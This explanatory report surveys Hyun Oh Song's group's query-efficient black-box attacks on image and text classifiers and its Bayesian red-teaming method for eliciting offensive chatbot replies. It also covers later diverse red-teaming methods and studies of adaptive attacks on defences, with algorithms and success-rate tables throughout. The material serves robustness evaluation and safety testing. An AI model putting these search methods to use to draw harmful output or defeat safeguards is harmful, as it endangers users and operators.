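# What Hyun Oh Song's black-box attack research implies for the reliability of deployed models

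## What is a black-box attack, and where does the work of Song's group fit?

In a black-box attack, someone tries to make a machine-learning model fail by sending it inputs and observing its outputs, without being able to see its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or compute its gradients. Most users of a commercial AI model have the same limited access, because the company that runs it exposes only an API, an interface through which programs send requests and receive answers. Research on these attacks is therefore relevant to how far anyone can rely on a model they can use only through an API.

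Hyun Oh Song leads the Machine Learning Lab at Seoul National University. Between 2019 and 2023, his group published two black-box attacks on classifiers and a method for finding failures in generative models, all designed to use few queries. In 2022, the group also published a defence for images that an attacker intercepts in transit.

### Adversarial examples and levels of access

Consider an image classifier behind an API. A user uploads a photograph of a cat, 299 pixels on each side, and the service returns a label. Internally the classifier computes a score for every class it knows and picks the class with the highest one. An adversarial example is a slightly altered copy of the photograph that the classifier gets wrong. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, state this formally. Let x be the original image, with every colour value scaled to lie between 0 and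 1, let y be its correct class, and let f_k be the score for class k. A valid image x̂ is an adversarial example for x if

argmax_k f_k(x̂) ≠ y  and  ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The second condition means that no colour value may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. A common choice is ε = 0.05, about 13 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully and can compute its gradient, which shows how to change each colour value to increase the classifier's error fastest. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes a step in that direction, trims the result back to the perturbation budget and repeats. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) ran 20 such steps against Inception v3, a well-known image network. The attack success rate, which is the share of correctly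 classified images that an attack turns into errors within its budgets, was 99.9%.

An attacker who doesn't have the model's weights depends heavily on what the API returns. Under score-based access, the attacker sees class probabilities, raw scores (logits) or the loss. Suppose the API returns "cat, 0.90" for an image of a cat. The attacker alters a patch of the image, sends it again and gets "cat, 0.87". The attacker keeps the change because it lowered the score for the correct class. A typical attack tracks the margin f_y(x̂) − max f_k(x̂), which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes. Once the margin drops below zero, the label has flipped.

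Decision-based access gives the attacker only the final label. Nearly every small change to the photograph still produces "cat", so the attacker learns almost nothing from it. Decision-based attacks therefore tend to start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and move it towards the original while the label stays wrong, as Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) describe in *BlackboxBench*. This takes many more queries than a score-based attack. Moon and colleagues (2019) put the number at up to a million per image. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defending against score-based attacks, reports a smaller gap, with thousands of queries for decision-based attacks and dozens for the strongest score-based ones. By either estimate, an operator who hides the scores considerably increases the number of queries an attacker needs.

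### Why queries are the main cost

An attacker who works through queries can often manage with modest hardware, since the model runs on someone else's machines, but typically has to pay for each query. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, give this cost as the reason attack designers try to use fewer queries. At an illustrative price of one dollar per thousand calls, an attack that needs 200 queries costs 20 cents per image, and one that needs half a million costs 500 dollars.

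Researchers set a query budget, the largest number of inputs the attacker may send. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet photographs, where any wrong label will do, the convention is 10,000 queries per image, and an attack that has not succeeded by then counts as a failure. Published query averages usually cover only the successes. A weak attack that fails on the hard images can therefore have a low average, because the queries it used on them are left out, so the average means little without the success rate.

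### Four papers from Song's group

Moon and colleagues opened the series with an attack on image classifiers. The group turned to text in 2022 with *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon and colleagues), which describes an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. The attack chooses the replacements by Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past queries and uses it to pick the next one. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applies the same kind of search to red teaming, the deliberate hunt for inputs that make a model fail so that its developers can fix the failures. Only one of the four papers, also from 2022, presents a defence, and it is for image models.

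| Paper | Target | Access assumed | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues, ICML 2019 | Image classifiers | Score-based (the loss for each input) | A wrong label within a fixed perturbation budget |
| Image defence, AAAI 2022 | Images on their way to a classifier | An outsider intercepts the image and alters it | Protection of the image against that alteration |
| Lee and colleagues, ICML 2022 | Text and protein classifiers | Score-based (logits) | A wrong label with few replaced elements |
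| Lee and colleagues, ACL 2023 | Chatbots, a text-continuation model, an image generator | The model's outputs, plus a score from a separate classifier | Many varied inputs that draw harmful output |

In the 2023 paper, the tester sees only the generative model's outputs, as under decision-based access, but uses a separate classifier to score how offensive each one is. This setup therefore fits neither of the two usual levels of access. The scores guide the search, and because they don't come from the model's operator, hiding the model's own probabilities would not remove them.

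Song and his co-authors point to commercial services as the realistic setting for their classifier attacks. Moon and colleagues name IBM's Watson, Google's vision API and Clarifai, and argue that such services show inference results but hide the weights. However, they ran their own measurements on publicly available networks rather than on those services.

### How the query count fell

One early approach avoided querying the target heavily. The attacker trains a substitute network to imitate the target's answers, uses the substitute's gradients to alter an image, and hopes that the altered image also fools the target. Moon and colleagues report that such images do not always transfer, especially when the attacker wants a particular wrong label, and that success rates were lower than those of attacks that estimate the target's own gradient from queries.

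The simplest way to estimate a gradient is one coordinate at a time. The attacker queries the model with one colour value raised slightly, queries again with it lowered slightly, and takes the difference between the outputs. Moon and colleagues say this method, which dates from 2017, needs about half a million queries for a moderately sized image. That is consistent with estimating one complete gradient, since an image of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour channels has 268,203 values, and two queries for each make 536,406. An attack that took several steps, each with a full estimate, would need several times as many.

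NES, short for natural evolution strategies, replaced the tour of coordinates with random probes in 2018. The attacker draws n random directions u_i, queries the image shifted a small distance σ forwards and backwards along each, and averages:

(1/σn) Σ [f(x + σu_i) − f(x − σu_i)] u_i,

where f is now the loss. A few dozen to a few hundred directions give a rough gradient, which is good enough to climb. Bandits, by some of the same researchers, made the estimate cheaper still with two assumptions. The gradient at one step resembles the gradient at the last, so old estimates remain useful, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can estimate whole tiles at once.

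Moon and colleagues noticed that PGD's final perturbations change most pixel values by the full +ε or −ε, so they searched directly over which blocks of the image to raise and which to lower, instead of estimating gradients. In their test on Inception v3, this took 722 queries on average, against 1,030 for Bandits and 1,660 for NES, and succeeded more often than either.

Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues released in December 2019, soon beat that record. It relies on the same observation about extremes but drops the fixed grid of blocks. It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each pushed at random to +ε or −ε in every colour channel. It then picks a square at a random position, pushes each colour channel inside it to one of the two extremes, and queries the model. The attack keeps the square if the margin shrinks and otherwise discards it and tries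 another. The first squares cover 5% of the image, roughly 67 pixels a side in the running example, and later ones shrink on a fixed schedule. The shape matters because convolutional networks scan an image with small square filters, and a square patch contains more complete filter positions than another shape of the same area. On ResNet-50, another standard network, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares and 339 when it changed the same number of randomly scattered pixels. On a third network, VGG-16-BN, the median was a single query, so the opening stripes were often enough.

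The table shows results for untargeted attacks on Inception v3, all with ε = 0.05 and a query budget of 10,000. SignHunter, a method from about the same time as Square Attack, estimates only the sign of each gradient component.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 80.3% | 1,660 | 900 | Moon and colleagues |
| Bandits | 94.9% | 1,030 | 286 | Moon and colleagues |
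| Song's group, 2019 | 98.5% | 722 | 237 | Moon and colleagues |
| SignHunter | 99.0% | 471 | 95 | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| Square Attack | 99.7% | 197 | 24 | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| Square Attack, 2026 re-run | 99.6% | 221 | 31 | Krone and colleagues |
| RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 | Krone and colleagues |

The comparison between the 2019 method and Square Attack is not quite direct. Andriushchenko and colleagues copied the figure of 722 from the original paper instead of rerunning the attack, and the two groups used different copies of the network and different samples of images. Bandits offers a rough check because it appears in both papers, averaging 1,030 queries in one and 957 in the other. The change in setup made little difference to Bandits, so it can hardly explain a fall from 722 to 197.

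Oe, Yamamura and colleagues (2025), in *Superpixel Attack*, compared Square Attack with the method of Song's group under identical conditions, on 19 ImageNet models with a tighter ε of 4/255. After 1,000 iterations the method of Song's group was ahead on 16 of the 19, though always by less than one percentage point. Most of these models had been through adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked images to make it resistant. On the ordinary ResNet-50 included with the software library PyTorch, Square Attack reached 84.64% and the method of Song's group 72.04%. (These rates include images that the model misclassified before any attack, which raises both numbers equally.) Square Attack thus seems to have a large advantage mainly on undefended models.

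Since then, progress on the Inception v3 test has nearly stopped. RIBA, the 2026 attack by Krone and colleagues, uses ideas from reinforcement learning. One component proposes perturbations, a second learns to predict how well each will score, and the first then trains against those predictions, with 120 updates for every real query. RIBA does not beat Square Attack's average on Inception v3, but it needs fewer queries on the hardest 5% of images, averaging 2,069 against 2,779. On a vision transformer, a newer type of network that does not rely on convolutional filters, RIBA's median is 79 queries against 102, although its average is higher. For an undefended classifier that reveals its scores, a fair estimate in 2026 is a couple of hundred queries on average and a few dozen for the typical image.

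Those numbers depend heavily on the perturbation budget and on what else the attacker has, such as a surrogate model. Zheng and colleagues, who implemented 29 query-based attacks in a common framework, found that score-based attacks that use a surrogate need fewer queries. But a surrogate does not guarantee a low query count. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to decide which pixels to attack first, then tries all eight combinations of +ε and −ε across a pixel's three colour channels. At ε = 4/255, it averaged 13,152 queries on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and succeeded on 60% of images. Its advantage is that its changes to the image are very hard to see.

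### What Song and his co-authors have said

Two of the papers include ethics statements. In the 2022 text paper, Lee and colleagues concede that someone could misuse their method against public text-classification APIs, but they believe the research can be a basis for better defences. In the 2023 paper, Lee and colleagues call methods that find failures with few queries "essential for cost-effective AI safety", because each API query usually costs money. They acknowledge that an adversary could use the same method to generate harmful content, but they expect research groups and companies to use the results to train safer models. Song is the corresponding author of both papers, but the statements represent all the authors' views, not only Song's.

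In its research statement, the Seoul National University Machine Learning Lab says it aims to build principled optimization algorithms for hard problems in machine learning. It lists adversarial robustness as one source of such problems, along with network compression, metric learning and reinforcement learning. The lab's current highlights begin with the compression of language and diffusion models, followed by reinforcement learning. Bayesian red teaming appears under "Black-Box Optimization", next to an algorithm for protein and molecular design, and neither classifier attack is listed. This suggests, though the lab does not say so, that the attack papers came at least as much from an interest in searching large spaces with few evaluations as from an interest in AI security.

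## How do the attacks on image and text classifiers work with so few queries?

Both classifier attacks search a finite set of possible changes to the input. The image attack chooses which parts of the image to brighten and which to darken, and the text attack chooses which words to replace and with what. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so both attacks save queries by using the results of earlier ones to decide what to test next.

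### The image attack

Let f be the classifier's loss, which rises as the classifier gets worse at recognizing the correct class. If an attacker changes an image x by a small amount δ, then

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_pδ_p,

where δ_i is the change to the i-th colour value and g_i is the matching component of the gradient. The perturbation budget lets each δ_i lie anywhere between −ε and +ε. Each term depends on only one δ_i, so the attacker can maximize them separately, with +ε wherever g_i is positive and −ε wherever it is negative. Geometrically, the allowed changes form a box, and the best one sits at a corner.

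The argument is only approximate, because a real network's loss is curved. But it fits the extreme values that Moon and colleagues saw in PGD's perturbations on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

An attacker without the gradient doesn't know the signs, but can now look for them directly. The problem becomes the choice of a set S. Every value in S goes up by ε, every other value goes down by ε, and F(S) is the loss of the resulting image. With p values there are 2^p possible sets, so the attack builds one step by step. It measures each step by its marginal gain, the change in loss from adding one element e:

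Δ(e | S) = F(S ∪ {e}) − F(S).

Since F(S) is already known, each gain costs one query.

This step-by-step approach has a guarantee when F is submodular, which means that adding an element to a set never increases F by more than adding it to a subset would. If F is also non-negative and the search inserts and deletes elements until no single change helps, either the final set or its complement has at least a third of the best possible value.

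A classifier's loss does not always behave this way, as a two-pixel example from the paper shows. Both pixels start at 0, ε is 1, and the loss is log(1 + e^(x₁ + x₂)). With both pixels lowered to −1, the loss is 0.127. Raising pixel 2 to +1 brings it to 0.693, a gain of 0.57. If pixel 1 is already at +1, the same change to pixel 2 takes the loss from 0.693 to 2.127, a gain of 1.43. The gain is larger when pixel 1 has already been raised, so F is not submodular.

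Moon and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, which subtracts a penalty for such violations. The penalty's multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of elements, so for a whole image the guarantee may be meaningless. The proof also assumes that the search has converged, but the attack as they ran it makes only one round of insertions and deletions per grid. Better support comes from a test on 100 random CIFAR-10 images, where greedy insertion reached losses comparable to those of white-box PGD and the search with deletions did slightly better.

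#### Lazy greedy search and coarse blocks

A plain greedy search retests every remaining element before each insertion, while the lazy version stores old gains and retests only the most promising elements. Suppose elements A, B and C have gains of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The attack inserts A and then retests B, whose gain is now 0.5. If returns diminish, C's gain cannot have risen above its stored 0.2, so the attack inserts B without another query for C. If B's gain had dropped to 0.1, the attack would have put B back in the list and tested C. Insertion stops when the best updated gain is no longer positive. A deletion pass follows and works the same way in reverse, returning elements to −ε where that raises the loss. Where returns increase, as in the two-pixel example, a stored gain can be too low, and the attack may miss a good element.

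Even so, testing every colour value once would take nearly 200,000 queries. The attack therefore starts with large blocks, assuming that neighbouring pixels mostly need the same sign. On ImageNet it works with a 256 × 256 pattern, which it stretches to fit the image, and divides each colour channel into blocks 32 pixels wide, giving 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 blocks. It processes them in batches of 64, so it can start improving the pattern before it has tested them all. If the classifier still classifies the image correctly after this round, the attack splits each block into four and continues from the current pattern. The median successful attack took 237 queries, not many more than the 192 needed to test each block once, so the typical attack probably ended before splitting any blocks.

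#### Results on images

The table gives success rates and average queries per success. The CIFAR-10 network had been through adversarial training.

| Test | ε | Query budget | Song's group | Bandits | NES | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, any wrong label | 0.05 | 10,000 | 98.5%, 722 | 94.9%, 1,030 | 80.3%, 1,660 | 99.9% |
| Inception v3, any wrong label | 0.01 | 10,000 | 81.3%, 2,141 | 72.4%, 2,318 | 48.2%, 3,598 | 99.5% |
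| Inception v3, a chosen wrong label | 0.05 | 100,000 | 99.9%, 7,485 | 92.3%, 26,421 | 99.7%, 16,284 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 network, any wrong label | 8/255 | 20,000 | 48.0%, 1,261 | 38.6%, 1,877 | 29.5%, 2,872 | 47.2% |

The advantage is larger when all three attacks are compared on the same images. On the images where NES succeeded in the 10,000-query test at ε = 0.05, the group's attack averaged 376 queries, Bandits 603 and NES 1,660. Forcing a particular wrong label took about ten times as many queries as causing any error.

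On the CIFAR-10 network, the black-box attack succeeded on eight more images per thousand than PGD, a white-box attack. Knowing the gradient may still help an attacker, since the difference is small and PGD took only 20 steps. But hiding the gradient gave this network almost no extra protection against an attacker with 20,000 queries per image. On Inception v3 at ε = 0.01, the white-box attack's success rate was 18 percentage points higher than the black-box attack's.

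### The text attack

Text has no equivalent of a small step up or down, so the attacker needs a list of acceptable replacements for each word. A ten-word sentence with five candidates for each word, counting the original, has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible versions. Most earlier attacks are greedy. They rank the words by importance once, then go down the ranking, fixing the best candidate at each position before moving on. Such an attack can examine at most 41 versions, the original plus four alternatives at each of ten positions. If two replacements work only in combination, it may never find them. The Blockwise Bayesian Attack, by Lee and colleagues, can reach any of the 9,765,625 versions.

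It cannot query them all, so it uses Bayesian optimization. The quantity to maximize, g(s), is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. The attack succeeds when g(s) reaches zero. To predict g for sentences it hasn't tried, the attack fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats the scores of any group of sentences as jointly normal. A kernel function K says how strongly the scores of two sentences should resemble each other. After some queries, the prediction for a new sentence s is

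mean = μ + kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(Y − μ)
variance = K(s, s) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k.

Y holds the observed scores, μ is the overall mean, σ² is a noise term, the matrix K contains the similarities between the sentences the attack has already queried, and k contains their similarities to s. The predicted mean gives more weight to the scores of sentences similar to s. The variance is small near the queried sentences and large far from them.

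The attack picks its next query by expected improvement,

EI(s) = E[max(g(s) − g*, 0)],

where g* is the best score so far. Say g* is −1.0. The model predicts −1.2 for one sentence, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and −1.5 for another, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The latter looks worse on average, but its expected improvement is about 0.2, against less than 0.001 for the former, because it has a real chance of scoring well above −1.0. The attack queries the uncertain sentence.

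#### Learning which words matter

The kernel starts from a fixed value for identical sentences and multiplies it by exp(−1/β_i) for every position i where two sentences differ. If β_i is 10, a different word at that position reduces the expected similarity by only about 10%, so the position hardly matters. If β_i is 0.5, the reduction is 86%. The attack re-estimates all the β values as answers come in, so its estimate of which words are important can change during the attack, while a greedy method keeps its initial ranking.

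Long texts create two further problems. The number of combinations grows exponentially with length, and the time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of past queries. Lee and colleagues deal with the length by dividing a text into blocks of 40 words and optimizing one block at a time, starting with the block whose deletion changes the score most. In each round, the attack may make as many queries on a block as the block has alternative words. The ten-word sentence would allow 40 queries, about as many as a greedy search uses to try replacements.

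To limit computing time, the attack fits its model to a subset of the past queries for the current block. It picks the first text at random, then repeatedly adds the one that differs most from those already in the subset. It also sends queries in batches of four, chosen to be promising and different from one another. Against an LSTM, an older type of language network, choosing batches this way instead of taking the four most promising texts raised the success rate on news sentences from 74.3% to 83.2%.

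Once the classifier gives a wrong answer, the attack tries to undo some of its changes to the text. It searches for nearby versions that have fewer changed words and are still misclassified, and stops after a set number of queries without progress. Against BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, the attack took 124 queries on average to find an adversarial news sentence, and this extra step raised the total to 217. In one protein test, the step reduced the share of altered elements from 9.3% to 2.3% but nearly tripled the query count.

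#### Results on text and proteins

In each comparison, Lee and colleagues gave their attack and the rival attack the same lists of candidate words, so any improvement comes from the search, not a looser choice of words. Each test used 500 samples. AG's News contains short news items in four topics, and IMDB contains long film reviews. The query averages here include failed attacks.

| Target | Candidate list | Attack | Success | Elements changed | Queries |
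|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG's News | WordNet | PWWS (greedy) | 57.1% | 18.3% | 367 |
| | | Song's group | 77.4% | 17.8% | 217 |
| BERT, IMDB | HowNet | Particle swarm search | 100% | 3.8% | 113,343 |
| | | Song's group | 100% | 3.3% | 352 |
| BERT, IMDB | HowNet | LSH (greedy) | 98.7% | 3.2% | 640 |
| | | Song's group | 99.8% | 3.0% | 411 |
| LSTM, enzyme or not | Exchangeable amino acids | TextFooler (greedy) | 83.8% | 3.2% | 619 |
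| | | Song's group | 99.8% | 2.9% | 285 |

The 300-fold saving on IMDB is so large mainly because particle swarm search, the method used for comparison, needs many queries to maintain a whole population of candidate texts. The new attack used only about a third fewer queries than LSH, a greedy method designed to save queries. The AG's News result is more impressive because the attack found many adversarial examples that the greedy search had missed, and used fewer queries.

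Lee and colleagues name Google's natural-language API and Amazon Comprehend as realistic settings, but they tested only research models that they ran themselves, as with the image attack.

### Do the word swaps keep the meaning?

In image attacks, ε limits how noticeable the change is. Word lists don't limit changes in meaning as reliably, since a single replacement can reverse a sentence. If a human reader would also change the label, the classifier hasn't made a mistake. Lee and colleagues print some examples that keep the original sentiment and some that arguably don't. In a restaurant review, "fantastic and exceptionally clean" becomes "gorgeous and exceptionally unpolluted", which is odd but still positive. In another review, the best massage the customer ever had becomes an "allright" one, and BERT's switch from positive to negative is hard to call an error.

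*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) had already raised this objection against earlier attacks. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the changes preserved meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler, whose word list Lee and colleagues reuse in some tests, averaged 3.28. Morris and colleagues then required the new words and sentences to be much more similar to the originals, and added a grammar checker. Ratings rose to about 4, but the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews.

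A better search may recover little of that loss. When Morris and colleagues replaced TextFooler's greedy search with a genetic algorithm under the strict rules, success on short film reviews rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%. Lee and colleagues did not test their attack under such rules. Their comparisons show that it searches a given list better than its rivals do, but its high success rates depend heavily on how permissive the lists are.

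The lists are very permissive. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 replacements that PWWS took from WordNet, a dictionary of synonyms, on AG's News. Only 20.2% were synonyms in the sense the sentence required. For instance, WordNet links "recommend" to "urge", but "urge" makes no sense in "I highly recommend it". Chiang and Lee used software to identify the intended sense, so the exact share is uncertain, but only a very large error would mean that most of the replacements were valid synonyms.

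A looser standard requires only that readers would still give the altered text its original label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested this with 378 people, using sentiment reviews altered by nine attacks. Participants labelled 88.8% of unaltered texts correctly and 71.9% of altered ones. For the four attacks whose word lists Lee and colleagues reuse, the rates were 85.9% for TextFooler, 74.8% for PWWS, 63.5% for particle swarm search and 55.4% for BAE, which takes its replacements from BERT. With the PWWS list, Lee and colleagues' attack fooled BERT on 88.3% of short film reviews. If its texts kept their label as often as those of PWWS, its success rate under the looser standard would be about 66%.

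Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that the number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether the original label still fit the text, though texts with more changes looked more suspicious and were harder to understand. This casts some doubt on the clean-up step, because reducing the number of replacements may make a text look more natural without ensuring that the remaining ones preserve the label.

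Later attacks have the same problem. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, report a success rate above 99% by automatic measures. But human judges in a 2024 competition found that only 7% of the texts in a sample of the attack's output preserved the original meaning. For another entry, described in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), the figure was 11%. One of that entry's changes turned a professional athlete into a "professional maid". The BeamAttack sample came entirely from a fact-checking dataset, where changing one detail can change the claim.

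Word changes are less likely to alter the correct label in sentiment and topic classification, especially in long texts. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that uses only the classifier's final label and also optimizes for similarity and fluency. Ten volunteers gave the correct label to 90.6% of its altered IMDB reviews but only 70.4% of its short film reviews. In a separate check, GPT-4o labeled texts from this attack and four older ones. It was right on 73% to 87% of the altered AG's News texts, compared with 89.4% of the originals, and on only 61% to 66% of the altered short reviews, compared with 91.5% of the originals. This makes the IMDB results the most convincing ones for the attack by Song's group, which changed only about 3% to 5% of the words in those reviews in the tests with the WordNet and HowNet lists. Its success rates on short reviews should be discounted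 the most.

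## What does the group's red-teaming method show about testing a model?

An attack on a classifier takes one input that the model handles correctly and tries to alter it so that the model gets it wrong. A developer testing a chatbot before release has a broader task, because any of millions of inputs might draw an offensive reply, and finding a hundred near-identical failures teaches the developer little more than finding one. Lee and colleagues (2023) adapted the search method from the group's text attack to this task and called it Bayesian red teaming.

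### How Bayesian red teaming works

The tester begins with a pool of candidate inputs, taken from recorded conversations or written by a language model. The largest pool in the paper held a million questions generated by Bloom, an openly available language model. A separate classifier scores each of the tested model's replies from −1 to 1, and any score above zero counts as a failure.

The method first sends 50 random inputs and fits a Gaussian process, the same kind of statistical model as in the text attack, to their scores. It represents each input as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, so a failure on one question raises the predicted score of similar questions. Without a correction, such a search would keep returning to the first weak spot it found. Each candidate u therefore has the value

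L(u) = f(u) − λ g(u),

where f(u) is the classifier's score for the model's reply and g(u) measures how repetitive the wording of the failures would become if u joined them. The tester can compute g without a query, so the Gaussian process only has to predict f. When the failures become more repetitive than the tester allows, the method raises the weight λ by 1%, and when they are varied enough, it lowers λ again.

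As in the text attack, the method chooses queries by expected improvement, but it caps past scores at zero, the failure threshold, so one extremely offensive reply does not raise the score that later inputs must beat. The method can therefore still choose a newly worded input that is likely to cause a mild failure.

The selection version sends inputs from the pool unchanged. The editing version can first replace up to three words with substitutes that a language model suggests. It uses one Gaussian process to predict which inputs could become most harmful after editing and another to choose the edits. Both versions can also consider how offensive the input itself is, which the tester can measure without querying the model.

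### What the search found

The table shows red-team success rates, the share of inputs that lead a model to produce output the classifier marks as harmful. BlenderBot-3B is an open chatbot with three billion parameters. Friend chat and Marv are chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Marv is prompted to be sarcastic. The adversarial pool consists of messages from conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots.

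| Method | BlenderBot-3B, Bloom pool | BlenderBot-3B, adversarial pool | Friend chat, adversarial pool | Marv, adversarial pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query budget | 20,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Random sampling | 0.8% | 25.2% | 10.7% | 35.5% |
| Most offensive inputs first | 7.8% | 57.2% | 40.8% | 85.4% |
| Best earlier generator | 12.0% | 52.6% | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| Selection | 10.3% | 50.2% | 40.4% | 76.3% |
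| Selection with input scores | 12.4% | 57.5% | 52.5% | 88.1% |
| Editing | 39.1% | 65.2% | 64.2% | 82.8% |

On the Bloom pool, random sampling found about 160 failures, selection 2,060 and editing 7,820. The best earlier generator, a language model fine-tuned on inputs that had already caused failures, found about 2,400. But it first required BlenderBot's replies to all million questions in the pool, which are not counted in the 20,000 queries.

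The advantage nearly disappears when offensive inputs reliably predict offensive replies. On the adversarial pool, sending BlenderBot the most offensive inputs first had a success rate of 57.2%, compared with 57.5% for selection using the same offensiveness scores. Against Marv, this simple rule beat even the editing version. But in a test on GPT-3, which used stored outputs from an existing dataset instead of live queries, the most toxic prompts produced toxic continuations less often than random ones did (24.0% against 34.1%). Selection with input scores reached 59.1% because it could learn from the results that the most toxic prompts were a poor choice.

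BlenderBot also failed on questions that looked harmless. Lee and colleagues removed every input that the classifier labeled offensive and allowed only edits that it labeled safe. On the Bloom questions, random sampling then succeeded 0.6% of the time, and editing that used input scores succeeded 15.6% of the time.

None of these figures measures how many separate weaknesses a model has. *ProbeLLM* (2026) distinguishes a failure case (one input with a bad output) from a failure mode (a recurring pattern of failures with a common cause). The penalty g compares only wording, so two differently phrased questions that exploit the same weakness count as varied.

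### What fixed and random tests miss

A tester who sent BlenderBot 100 random questions from the Bloom pool would have a 45% chance of seeing no failure, although the pool contains thousands of inputs that cause one. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) looked for ordinary mistakes in much newer assistants that answer questions about meetings, using natural questions that weren't meant to provoke. A search that learned from earlier results found 2.5 times as many failures per question as random probing. The gain was much smaller than on the Bloom pool, but it suggests that the benefit of search isn't limited to offensive language or weak chatbots.

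Fixed tests are even less reliable for judging a defence, since the defender may have built it with those tests in mind. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 defences meant to stop users from getting forbidden output or outsiders from hijacking a model through text it reads. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. Adaptive attacks, which the researchers adjusted to each defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

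The same study limits what we can conclude when Bayesian red teaming finds few failures. Nasr and colleagues also object to evaluations that run a general-purpose automated attack on a modest budget, and they report that skilled people still often outperform automated methods. Bayesian red teaming searches only a prepared pool of inputs and a few word changes, so it could easily miss failures that such people would find.

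### Defences that only hide the gradient

Some tests give false reassurance because they rely on the model's gradient, which a defence can make uninformative. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) describes this technique, gradient masking, as a common defence. A gradient-based attack such as PGD then fails even if many adversarial examples exist. A search that only compares the model's outputs avoids this problem because it doesn't use the gradient. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried one such search, Square Attack, on a defence that had defeated PGD through gradient masking, and a single run brought the model's accuracy close to zero.

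AutoAttack, a widely used package for testing image classifiers, includes Square Attack partly for this reason. The package, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), combines Square Attack with three gradient-based attacks and counts an image as safe only if all four attacks fail on it.

The image attack from Song's group can serve the same purpose as AutoAttack, though it is not part of it. Knowing the gradient should never hurt an attacker, so a black-box attack that does much better than PGD is a sign of gradient masking. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the group's attack did only slightly better than PGD, which does not suggest masking.

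Gradient-free attacks can also miss weaknesses. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes models with masked gradients that Square Attack could beat individually but not in a randomized ensemble. Random variation in the ensemble's answers probably makes it harder to measure whether a change to the image has helped the attack. One such ensemble kept about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a version of AutoAttack for randomized models, which contains only gradient-based attacks. The paper attributes this result to gradient masking rather than real robustness.

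### Later methods and the problem of repetition

In much of the later work, the group trains an attacker, a language model that writes test prompts and is rewarded when the target's reply is harmful. With plain reinforcement learning, the attacker tends to settle on whichever prompt gets the highest reward. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an attacker trained this way succeeded 98% of the time against Gemma-2b-it, a small chat model from Google, by writing almost the same prompt over and over. Its prompts worked on only one of ten other models.

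In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) added a reward for prompts unlike earlier ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues instead used a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If two prompts have rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, a pure reward-maximizer produces only the first, while a GFlowNet produces them in a ratio of 9 to 8.

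To turn rewards into probabilities, a GFlowNet has to divide by Z, the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts, and estimating Z makes training unstable. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, avoid the estimate by comparing prompts in pairs. They train the attacker, whose probability for a prompt is π(y), to minimize

[log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) − log(R(y₁)/R(y₂))]².

Z would appear on both sides of the ratio, so it cancels out.

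Kwon and colleagues compared several methods by using each to generate 1,024 prompts for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open chat model. They grouped the successful prompts by meaning and counted the groups.

| Method | Success rate | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with curiosity reward | 36.8% | 4 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
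| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

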